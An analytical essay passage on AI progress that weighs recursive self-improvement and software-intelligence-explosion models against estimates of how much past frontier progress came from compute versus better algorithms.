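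A future discovery might be harder for rivals to match. Patel suggested that the first company with an AI that learns on the job could put copies of it into every occupation and combine what they learned, so that its lead would grow with use. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but said his strong intuition was that companies would specialize instead, because a rival would not want to repeat learning that another company had already done. Neither the transformer nor o1 worked this way, so their history doesn't show whether rivals could catch up with such a company.

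### Would a decisive algorithm still need large compute?

If Byrnes is right about the gaming chip, tens of thousands of groups around the world would have enough compute to train the new kind of AI once they knew how. The discoverer would then have thousands of potential rivals instead of a handful, and would need to keep the method secret or move very fast. Byrnes thinks the first such system might move fast enough to gain an overwhelming advantage.

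Compute would still be useful then. Byrnes expects AI to surpass people partly through larger networks, faster thinking and many copies working together, all of which take chips. Sutskever says a company doesn't need the most compute to prove an idea, but more compute helps it build the best system. He thinks compute becomes one of the big differences between companies once they all use the same approach.

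Alexander argues that the existing leaders could take up a new approach quickly. The transformer's successors had to wait for larger computers, but a frontier laboratory willing to bet on a new method today already has the computers. He also thinks a new method could arrive soon, based on Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a situation will last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, which gives an even chance of something equally revolutionary within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. This forecast is very crude, but it doesn't depend on any theory of the brain.

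In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues also list paradigm shifts to new approaches as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI more capable than large organizations of people. The other routes are more scaling, large groups of AI agents working together, and AI that improves itself. Several could happen at once, so a company might scale up a new kind of algorithm as soon as it had one.

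Byrnes imagines an algorithm that needs a thousandth of the compute. It would put a laboratory ahead of a rival with a hundred times as many chips, but only until the rival learned the algorithm.

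## The argument that AI systems will discover better algorithms

People invented the transformer and worked out how to train the first reasoning models. The third position is that AI systems will take over this work, and that each discovery will make them better at finding the next one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design even better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

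The conclusion of this argument doesn't follow from its first step, which is itself hard to dispute. Each machine might design a better one, but by a smaller margin each time. If the first were 10% better than people, the next 5% better than that, the next 2.5% and so on, the machines would level off at about 21% better than people.

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky used a comparison with a nuclear reactor to try to explain when the margins would grow instead. But neither had good measurements of how fast AI software was improving or how much research it took. Some were available by 2025, and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used them in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no new chips, which they call a software intelligence explosion.

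### More researchers on the same chips

Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in early 2025 that the chips needed to train one could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

Now suppose the model can do every task in AI research. The company puts the copies to work on better algorithms, and they find one that halves the compute a copy needs. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. If the improvement is in training, the company can train a more capable model with the same compute, which gives it better researchers rather than more. Either way, more research gets done, which leads to the next improvement. Eth and Davidson assumed that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about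 every six months. They guessed that the doubling time might fall to a month or two once AI did all the research.

The first such systems might need a lot of compute to run. If an AI needed thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect later efficiency gains to reduce the compute needed, so they think this would delay the process but not prevent it.

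The more serious obstacle is that researchers find the easy improvements first. Progress will speed up only if the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

### Three small cases

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model. At the start, the company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After a certain number of papers, efficiency doubles and the chips can run two researchers. After more papers it doubles again and they can run four. The model has three possible outcomes:

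| Outcome | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress fizzles | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Progress holds steady | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

In every row, improvements get harder to find. In the first row, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, but there are only twice as many researchers to write them, so it takes 50% longer. In the last row, each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers, so it takes less time than the one before. Any number of doublings in that row would take no more than eight months in total. Taken literally, the model gives infinite efficiency by then, so something outside it would have to stop the process first.

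These cases differ in their returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In the table, *r* is about 0.6 in the first row, exactly 1 in the second and about 1.7 in the third.

Software can improve quickly even if each doubling takes longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in 300 days, and progress continues to slow after that. If *r* is 3 instead, the second doubling takes 19 days and the fifth takes less than 5.

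Researchers can estimate *r* from human research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Eth and Davidson adjusted these figures for language models and for a world with no new chips, and arrived at 0.5 to 2. They think a software intelligence explosion is at least fairly likely, but their range includes all three rows of the table.

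### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The toy model assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and gives a more general condition in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another, if everything else stays the same. If 1% more fertilizer gives 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity of wheat to fertilizer is 0.3.

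Three elasticities are enough for the basic case:

- *d* is the direct effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries. It is the percentage change in the pace of improvement when algorithms are 1% more efficient but the AI systems doing research are no more capable.
- *a* is the percentage gain in AI capability from algorithms that are 1% more efficient.
- *b* is the percentage gain in the pace of improvement from AI systems that are 1% more capable.

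Progress in algorithms accelerates on its own, with human labour and compute fixed, if

d + a × b > 1

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the pace of improvement divided by the level of efficiency. Suppose algorithmic efficiency stands at 100 and rises by 10 a year, a growth rate of 10%. When it reaches 101, it has to rise by 10.1 a year to keep growing at 10%. So a 1% higher level requires a 1% faster pace to hold the growth rate steady. Growth speeds up if the pace rises by more than 1% and slows down if it rises by less.

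The direct effect *d* can be positive, because known methods help people find new ones, or negative, because the easy discoveries have already been made. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that *d* is well below 1, so those industries need more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. AI has the extra term *a* × *b* because AI systems can do some of the research.

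The toy model meets this condition. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers and therefore the number of papers, so *a* × *b* is 1 in every row. The rows differ only in the direct effect, which is −0.58 in the fizzling case, 0 in the steady case and 0.42 in the accelerating case. Adding this to *a* × *b* gives totals of 0.42, 1 and 1.42.

### Why full automation is not enough

Cunningham and colleagues show that a machine able to do all the research wouldn't be sufficient for an explosion, although Good assumed it would be. In the accelerating case, suppose AI still does all the research, but doubling the number of AI researchers raises the pace of discovery by only 41% because many of them duplicate each other's work. Then *a* × *b* falls from 1 to 0.5, the total falls from 1.42 to 0.92, and progress fizzles. A shortage of compute for experiments could have the same effect.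 AI that does only part of the research could also meet the condition, as long as each gain in capability speeds up discovery enough.

The elasticities can also change, so an acceleration may start and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two jobs that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only the first. Making that job ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million. Making it a hundred times cheaper cuts the total only a little further, to $50.5 million. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can run at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts it is good at until the remaining parts limit further progress.

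A surge could also be narrow. AI systems might become very good at improving code and training methods, where a computer can check the result, while improving much more slowly at other valuable work. In that case, faster algorithmic progress might not speed up economic growth.

Training also takes time. If each new generation of AI needs a training run of several months, each cycle of the loop takes at least that long. Eth and Davidson answer that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its runs. With a thirtyfold gain, for example, it could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time.

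The calculation leaves out the flywheel that OpenAI's Friar described, in which better models bring in money for more compute. When Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop, acceleration becomes easier to reach, although they expect it to be slower than the software loop.

### How close the loop is to the threshold

Nobody has measured *d*, *a* and *b* directly for frontier AI. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three quantities that are easier to estimate, whose product has to exceed 1.

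The first quantity is the returns to research. These equal 1 under the assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs (people and chips) both triple each year.

The second is the gain in AI capability from better algorithms, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Past models gained about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a tenfold gain in efficiency would add the same number of points, which is 6.5 in the units their formula uses.

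The third is the increase in research productivity from each additional ECI point. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is roughly 1, the loop sustains itself if each point makes research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI sped up engineering. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that using Claude made them about four times faster. Compounded over 16 points, a gain of 9% per point gives about that speed-up, while 15% would give more than ninefold. With the 9% figure, the product of the three quantities is about 0.6,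 and they conclude that AI progress is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The fourfold figure is self-reported by staff, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also measures help with human tasks, which are only one input to research. Both problems suggest the true figure is below 9%. The survey also appeared with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't match the 16-point gap exactly.

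Other problems make a self-sustaining acceleration seem more likely. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all kinds of improvement are counted. If that is right, and research inputs only triple, the threshold falls to between 7% and 8%, below the 9% estimate. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the effect seems to be growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points would have added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues say their model does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

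### How large a surge could be

Even if progress accelerates, the surge could be small. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden put the probability at about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and at about 20% that it would compress more than ten years.

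A "year of progress" means the amount of progress that compute and software together have produced per year recently. The forecast starts on the day a company deploys AI that can do all of its AI research, and does not predict when that will happen. Davidson and Houlden define this AI as a system that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They also assume that the company gets no more compute, that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons, and that increases in effective compute keep improving models as much as they have in recent years.

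They then ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research at the start (*r*) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of progress left before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Faster progress from doubling the number of researchers | 11% | 23% | 52% |

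The 60% forecast depends heavily on the first row, the initial jump in speed from having a vast new research staff. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from compute. An eightfold speed-up in software therefore gives four years of overall progress in one year, even without further acceleration. Ten years of progress in one year would take a twentyfold speed-up in software on average, and at the median starting speed that requires the feedback loop to accelerate as well.

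Davidson and Houlden's median for the initial speed-up is 8 times, lower than the estimates they collected. Five AI researchers who answered a survey gave estimates equivalent to about 10 times faster software progress when asked for the total, and 28 times when asked about each source of speed-up separately. A simple economic model gave 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

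Their value for *r* depends much more on judgement. They start from the image recognition estimate of 1.4 and double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable researchers. They raise it to 4 to allow for improvements made after pretraining. Then they lower it to 3 because compute for experiments is fixed, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger computers for finding new methods. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because improvements will probably be harder to find by 2030, which leaves 1.2, just above the threshold of 1. Reasonable people could change any of these steps and get a value below 1.

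In the model, the surge ends because software approaches a limit. No algorithm could run a human-level mind on a pocket calculator. Davidson and Houlden assume that *r* falls steadily to zero at the limit. If *r* starts at the median of 1.2, it drops below 1 about a sixth of the way there. After that, each doubling takes longer than the last, though software could still improve a great deal.

Their estimate of the limit starts with the human brain. They put the computation in a person's learning up to adulthood at about 10²⁴ operations, and guess that the first AI able to do all AI research will take 10²⁸ operations to train. Matching the brain's efficiency would then be a 10,000-fold gain, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), though they allow for a range of two to six. They add another four to ten for improvements on the brain, such as better teaching material, far more of it,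 and direct communication between the AIs doing research. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) used similar reasoning in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* and arrived at about 13.

These numbers are very uncertain. The brain shows that the first part of these gains is possible, but it isn't an example of the rest, and nobody knows whether AI researchers could reach the rest on today's kind of chip. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and trust at most one significant figure of its results. When they changed the model so that AI sped up research gradually before full automation, with some more favourable assumptions, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from about 20% to about 30%. They are more confident that progress over a year could easily be three times as fast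 as now, and that it won't be 30 times as fast unless AI finds a radically new approach.

### Algorithms that AI systems have already found

AI systems already discover algorithms, some of which save compute. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by a kind of artificial evolution. A person supplies a working program and an automatic test that scores it. Language models from Google's Gemini family suggest changes to the code, the test scores each new version, and the best versions go into a database. The models see some of these when they suggest further changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for this case in 56 years.

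AlphaEvolve also made Google's data centres more efficient by writing a program that helps assign jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if its processor is mostly idle, and the program leaves fewer machines in that state. It recovers on average 0.7% of the computing resources across all of Google's data centres. For a fleet of a million machines, that would be like adding 7,000.

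Another of AlphaEvolve's discoveries completes the loop in Good's argument, though the effect was small. It found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, the model AlphaEvolve runs on. This made the operation 23% faster on average but cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, because most of that time is spent on other things. The work took days of automated experiments instead of the months engineers would have needed.

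A saving of 1% is worth a lot of money to Google but is far too small to start an explosion. AlphaEvolve has since become a regular tool at Google. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that engineers use it to help design the next generation of Google's AI chips, and that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's result doesn't show that AlphaEvolve could do the same for Gemini, which Google's engineers had already worked hard to optimize.

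The deepest algorithm that AI has found so far saves almost no computation. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. With the textbook method, the running time grows with the square of the list's length, and decades of research had produced only slight improvements. Many computer scientists assumed that no method could do substantially better, and used this assumption to argue that other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) disproves the assumption with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had earlier tried a similar approach without success, simplified and strengthened the algorithm after Claude found it.

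The new algorithm reduces the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, this cuts the number of steps by about 1.6%. This estimate ignores constant factors, the fixed overhead that the exponent leaves out, and a complicated method could easily have enough overhead to be slower in practice. The exponent alone would halve the work only if the list had more than 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

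Others improved on the result within days. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different method that takes about five pages to explain, and extended it to sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms. The discovery taught people something important about computation. It is also strong evidence that AI can do original research on algorithms, which is the first step of the argument. But it doesn't support the second step, which requires the discovery to make AI cheaper to train or run.

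Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment that offers some evidence on how long AI can keep finding useful improvements. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost more at the start, at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly.

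AlphaEvolve scored every attempt automatically, and a computer could check the main results on 3SUM step by step. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with problems where a computer can check the answers, such as making a trained model cheaper to run, and less with designing new kinds of network. Even an AI system would usually have to train models to test a new design.

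## How much past progress came from compute and how much from algorithms

Davidson and Houlden assumed in their forecast that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from compute. Nobody can observe that split directly, because a new model usually has both more training compute and newer methods, and its developer doesn't train a second copy with the old methods for comparison. Researchers instead estimate the split from records of many past models. Their estimates of algorithms' share range from less than a fifth of the gains at the frontier to well over half.

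### Separating compute from date

Three invented models show how the estimate works:

| Model | Year | Training compute (operations) | Ability score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2024 | 10²⁵ | 130 |
| B | 2024 | 10²⁶ | 145 |
| C | 2025 | 10²⁵ | 142 |

A and B came out in the same year, so the 15 points between them come from ten times the compute. A and C used the same compute, so the 12 points between them come from a year of better methods. Gaining 12 points through compute alone would take 10^(12/15), or about 6.3, times as much compute, so algorithmic efficiency has risen by that factor in a year.

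Real models rarely come in matched pairs, so researchers fit an equation to all of them at once:

ability = k + b × log₁₀(compute) + g × year

Here k is a constant, b is the gain from ten times the compute, and g is the yearly gain at fixed compute. Efficiency grows by a factor of 10^(g/b) a year. In the example, b is 15 and g is 12.

Researchers credit g to algorithms, but it includes every improvement over time that compute doesn't explain. Some of that comes from better training data and from any training aimed at the benchmarks themselves, which raises scores more than it improves a model's performance on real work.

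Researchers compare the two contributions using logarithms, because multiplying compute by a given factor adds about the same number of points each time. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold. Effective compute then grows 24-fold a year, with algorithms supplying ln 6 / ln 24, or 56%, of the growth and compute supplying the other 44%.

Algorithms' share of progress depends on how fast both training compute and efficiency grow. If companies increased training compute only 1.2-fold a year while efficiency still grew sixfold, algorithms would supply 91% of the growth, even though researchers were finding improvements no faster than before.

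A simpler method is to pick one level of ability and track how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. Epoch AI's Anson Ho gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that used the same training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad knowledge test. Comparing it with other GPT models implies that efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year. But this method can be badly wrong when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone, at fivefold a month, would imply that efficiency grows about 244-million-fold a year.

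### Estimates from public data

In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the efficiency of pretraining was rising about threefold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of ability halves about every seven and a half months. They based this on each model's number of parameters and training tokens, which largely determine how much compute pretraining takes. Their estimate is now mainly of historical interest, since it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. It was also very uncertain, and with newer data its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

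Ho and colleagues also tried to determine whether new methods mainly let developers use less data or smaller networks. The data savings seemed to matter more, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed that result. The estimate of the total gain was less sensitive to those changes.

In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gave a higher estimate of about sixfold a year. Its scoring method, the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, rests on the formula

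score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model whose ability is one unit higher than the difficulty scores 73%.

Ho and his co-authors fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They didn't use release dates or compute, so the ability scores don't assume how much progress came from compute or algorithms. On the resulting scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They then compared these abilities with estimates of training compute.

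The sixfold figure comes from their main method, and two other methods in the same paper gave tenfold and twentyfold. A separate estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) came out at threefold. The last column below shows the share that algorithms would supply if training compute grew fourfold a year:

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range | Algorithms' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
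| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5–64× | 44% |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3× | 2–40× | 44% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2–50× | 56% |
| The same paper, direct observation | 10× | 2–400× | 62% |
| The same paper, ordinary regression | 20× | 7–40× | 68% |

The central estimates look close to an even split, but the ranges are very wide. If algorithms improved twofold a year, they would supply a third of the growth, and if they improved fiftyfold, about three-quarters.

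Ho's own best guess in 2026, which includes training after pretraining, was a gain of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He admits his answer might change from day to day. He thinks a gain of several times a year is believable because different methods agree, but that the evidence can't support a precise figure.

### The "secret sauce" study

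In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark.

The paper's equation has terms for training compute, the period in which a model was released, and the company that developed it. The period term measures the effect of methods that spread through the whole field. The company term measures a developer's lasting advantage over others with the same compute, which is the "secret sauce" in the paper's title. The remaining variation is specific to each model.

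Researchers found that ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Shared methods improved efficiency 7.5-fold between the first period and the last. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain was roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the 2024 estimate of threefold.

Mertens and colleagues therefore credit compute because of how much it grew, not because they found unusually slow progress in shared methods. In their data, the training compute of the top model rose almost 5,000-fold from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, compared with a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency. By the logarithmic calculation, compute supplies about 81% of the total. In their own fuller calculation, compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, and more compute could explain the whole improvement from one to the other.

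The result for the frontier doesn't hold for models in general. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in performance, and company-specific effects explain 14–18%. Almost half of the variation is specific to individual models. Even among models from the same developer, and after adjusting for release period, a model near the top of the efficiency range uses its compute about 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom.

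Better methods also made smaller models much more useful. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15%, corrected for lucky guesses, fell about 50-fold. So a company can gain a lot from good methods without overtaking rivals that train much larger models.

Ending the frontier comparison with GPT-4.5 favours compute, because GPT-4.5 was an exceptionally large model but not OpenAI's best. The reasoning model o1, which OpenAI had released earlier, scores 2.28 at its high setting on the Rosetta Stone scale, while GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. If the comparison had ended with o1, reinforcement learning would have accounted for more of the progress.

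### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Kaplan, by contrast, claims that algorithms have dominated progress in recent years. He notes that most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations. He adds that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, so the limit isn't low because of Anthropic leaving out the later stages of training.

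A run of 10²⁶ operations is small for a company of Anthropic's size. It would take roughly 70 million H100-hours at a realistic speed and cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Anthropic's entire estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could have done it in about two and a half days. A company with only 50,000 H100s could do it in about two months, provided it already knew how to get the same results from those operations.

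The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov argues that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov had earlier guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶, but now thinks several of them probably took less than 10²⁶, which would make the earlier guess at least three times too high for those models.

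Kaplan's statement has an advantage over every public regression because he knows how much compute Anthropic used. But it gives only an upper limit on most of the runs, so people outside the company can't use it to calculate how much algorithms contributed.

His claim also bears on regulation. California and New York set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in their frontier AI laws, and Anthropic wants to lower it to 10²⁵ for large developers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He acknowledges that Anthropic can't see its rivals' figures. Anthropic's support for a rule that would cover more of its own models makes the disclosure somewhat more credible, although the company also benefits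 commercially from a reputation for efficiency.

Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ operations, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because the developer would need a lot of it for running experiments, generating synthetic training data and reinforcement learning.

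### Different years and different growth in compute

Kaplan's account and that of Mertens and colleagues may both be right, partly because they describe different years. The data from Mertens and colleagues end in March 2025, after the largest training runs had grown quickly for some time. That growth then slowed. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and by early 2026 Epoch AI was describing a year in which capabilities had risen without much growth in training compute. When compute barely grows, algorithms account for most of the progress even if they improve no faster than before.

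This can't explain the whole disagreement, because Kaplan's claim covers "recent years", not just 2026. The rest may come from weaknesses in the regressions.

One weakness is that newer models also tend to use more compute. Suppose every new model used exactly four times the compute of the models from a year before, and scores rose by 21 points a year. An equation in which compute supplied 9 of those points and better methods 12 would fit the data, but so would one in which compute supplied all 21 or none, and more data of this kind could not show which was right.

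Researchers can separate the effects of compute and algorithms only because some models depart from the trend, such as small models that came out late. Compute varies widely among the models Mertens and colleagues studied, with those near the top of the range using over 1,300 times as much as those near the bottom. But most of those models are far from the frontier, where the effect of compute might be different. Distillation also distorts the comparison. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model that taught it, and its training took only 3% as much compute. Researchers usually leave out the teacher's compute, which makes the small model look much more efficient than it is. This may have inflated the estimate for Microsoft. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft gets about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers do, but its Phi models learned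 largely from artificial data.

The simple equation also assumes that a new method gives the same efficiency gain at every scale. An experimental study attributes most of the measured gain to a few methods whose advantage grows with training compute. If that is right, part of the gain depends on both the method and the compute, so it can't be divided cleanly between them.

### How overestimated compute would bias the results

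Companies with closed models rarely publish their training compute, so researchers have to estimate it. If they overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, the estimated growth rates would not change, because only the constant k in the equation would be wrong. But the growth rates would be wrong if the errors grew over time.

Suppose training compute really grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold. Researchers' guesses about compute start out correct, but overshoot by a further factor of two each year:

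| | True figures | With the wrong guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly growth in training compute | 4× | 8× |
| Yearly growth in efficiency | 6× | 3× |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 24× | 24× |
| Share supplied by algorithms | 56% | 35% |

The models are as good as before, so the total stays at 24-fold, but growth that came from better methods is attributed to compute. This error alone would make a true sixfold gain look like the threefold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024.

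Overestimating one company's compute, by contrast, makes that company look less efficient than it is. If researchers think a Claude model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train when it took 10²⁶, Anthropic looks a third as efficient as it is. Errors like this would hide the kind of advantage that Mertens and colleagues were looking for.

Some errors make algorithms look more important than they were. If researchers overestimate compute for some models and underestimate it for others, the models that seem to have the most compute will include many whose compute was overestimated. These will perform worse than expected, so extra compute will seem to improve ability less than it does. Because newer models tend to use more compute, the regression will then attribute some of the effect of compute to the passage of time, and so to algorithms.

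The 5,000-fold figure may be too high. Meta trained Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. Mertens and colleagues count six operations per parameter for each token, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Training a model with 5,000 times as much compute would take about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. At $2 an hour for an H100, that would cost almost $6 billion, far more than the $500 million or so that Epoch AI estimates for all of OpenAI's final training runs in 2024.

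The compute figure for GPT-4.5 therefore looks about ten times too high. If compute grew 500-fold instead of 5,000-fold, and efficiency still improved 7.5-fold, compute would still supply about 76% of the total. This is only a rough check, because correcting the data might change the 7.5-fold estimate too. But it suggests that the error doesn't overturn the conclusion about the period up to early 2025.

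Kaplan's correction is harder to apply to their study. It shows that outsiders have tended to guess too high for Claude, but not whether they did the same for other companies' models or whether their error has grown.

### Reinforcement learning is hard to count

Mertens and colleagues use a formula designed for pretraining, six operations per parameter for each token. It doesn't cover the many attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning, and companies publish little about how much compute these attempts take.

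Like GPT-4o and o3, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss but differed in ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index as 130, 133 and 140. A regression that counts only pretraining compute would attribute such a gain to better methods, but some of the gain may have come from extra compute outside pretraining.

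Uncounted compute would therefore make algorithms look more important than they are. Gaps in the data could also hide real progress in methods. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained about tenfold in efficiency on science and mathematics tests, and most of the estimates in the first table above don't fully capture such gains. There isn't enough public data to estimate a reliable yearly trend for this stage of training.

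### One company and the average of all companies

Regressions like the one in Ho's earlier work assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this could make an estimate much too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Companies with good researchers can often afford large training runs too, so a regression that ignores differences between companies may attribute the effect of their researchers' skill to compute.

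Mertens and colleagues allow for such differences, but they assume each company's advantage stays the same over the whole period. If a company's private methods improved quickly near the end, some of that progress would be counted as unexplained variation between individual models, which also includes luck and specialization and is larger than the company effects. Algorithms could therefore greatly improve one company's models even if a study of the whole industry found only modest shared progress.

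Public scores suggest that companies' progress speeds up at different times. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist writes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed a similar change only in late 2025. OpenAI led the industry after the first change and Anthropic after the second, so the two did not combine to make the frontier advance four times as fast. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later.

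An industry average would not separate these two changes. Kaplan's statement describes Anthropic's view of progress at a time when its models were improving unusually fast, and it may not hold for OpenAI or Google.

### The compute behind better algorithms

The experiments that produced better algorithms also used compute, but dividing past progress between compute and algorithms counts only the compute used to train each model. Even an exact division would therefore not settle whether compute or algorithms decide leadership.

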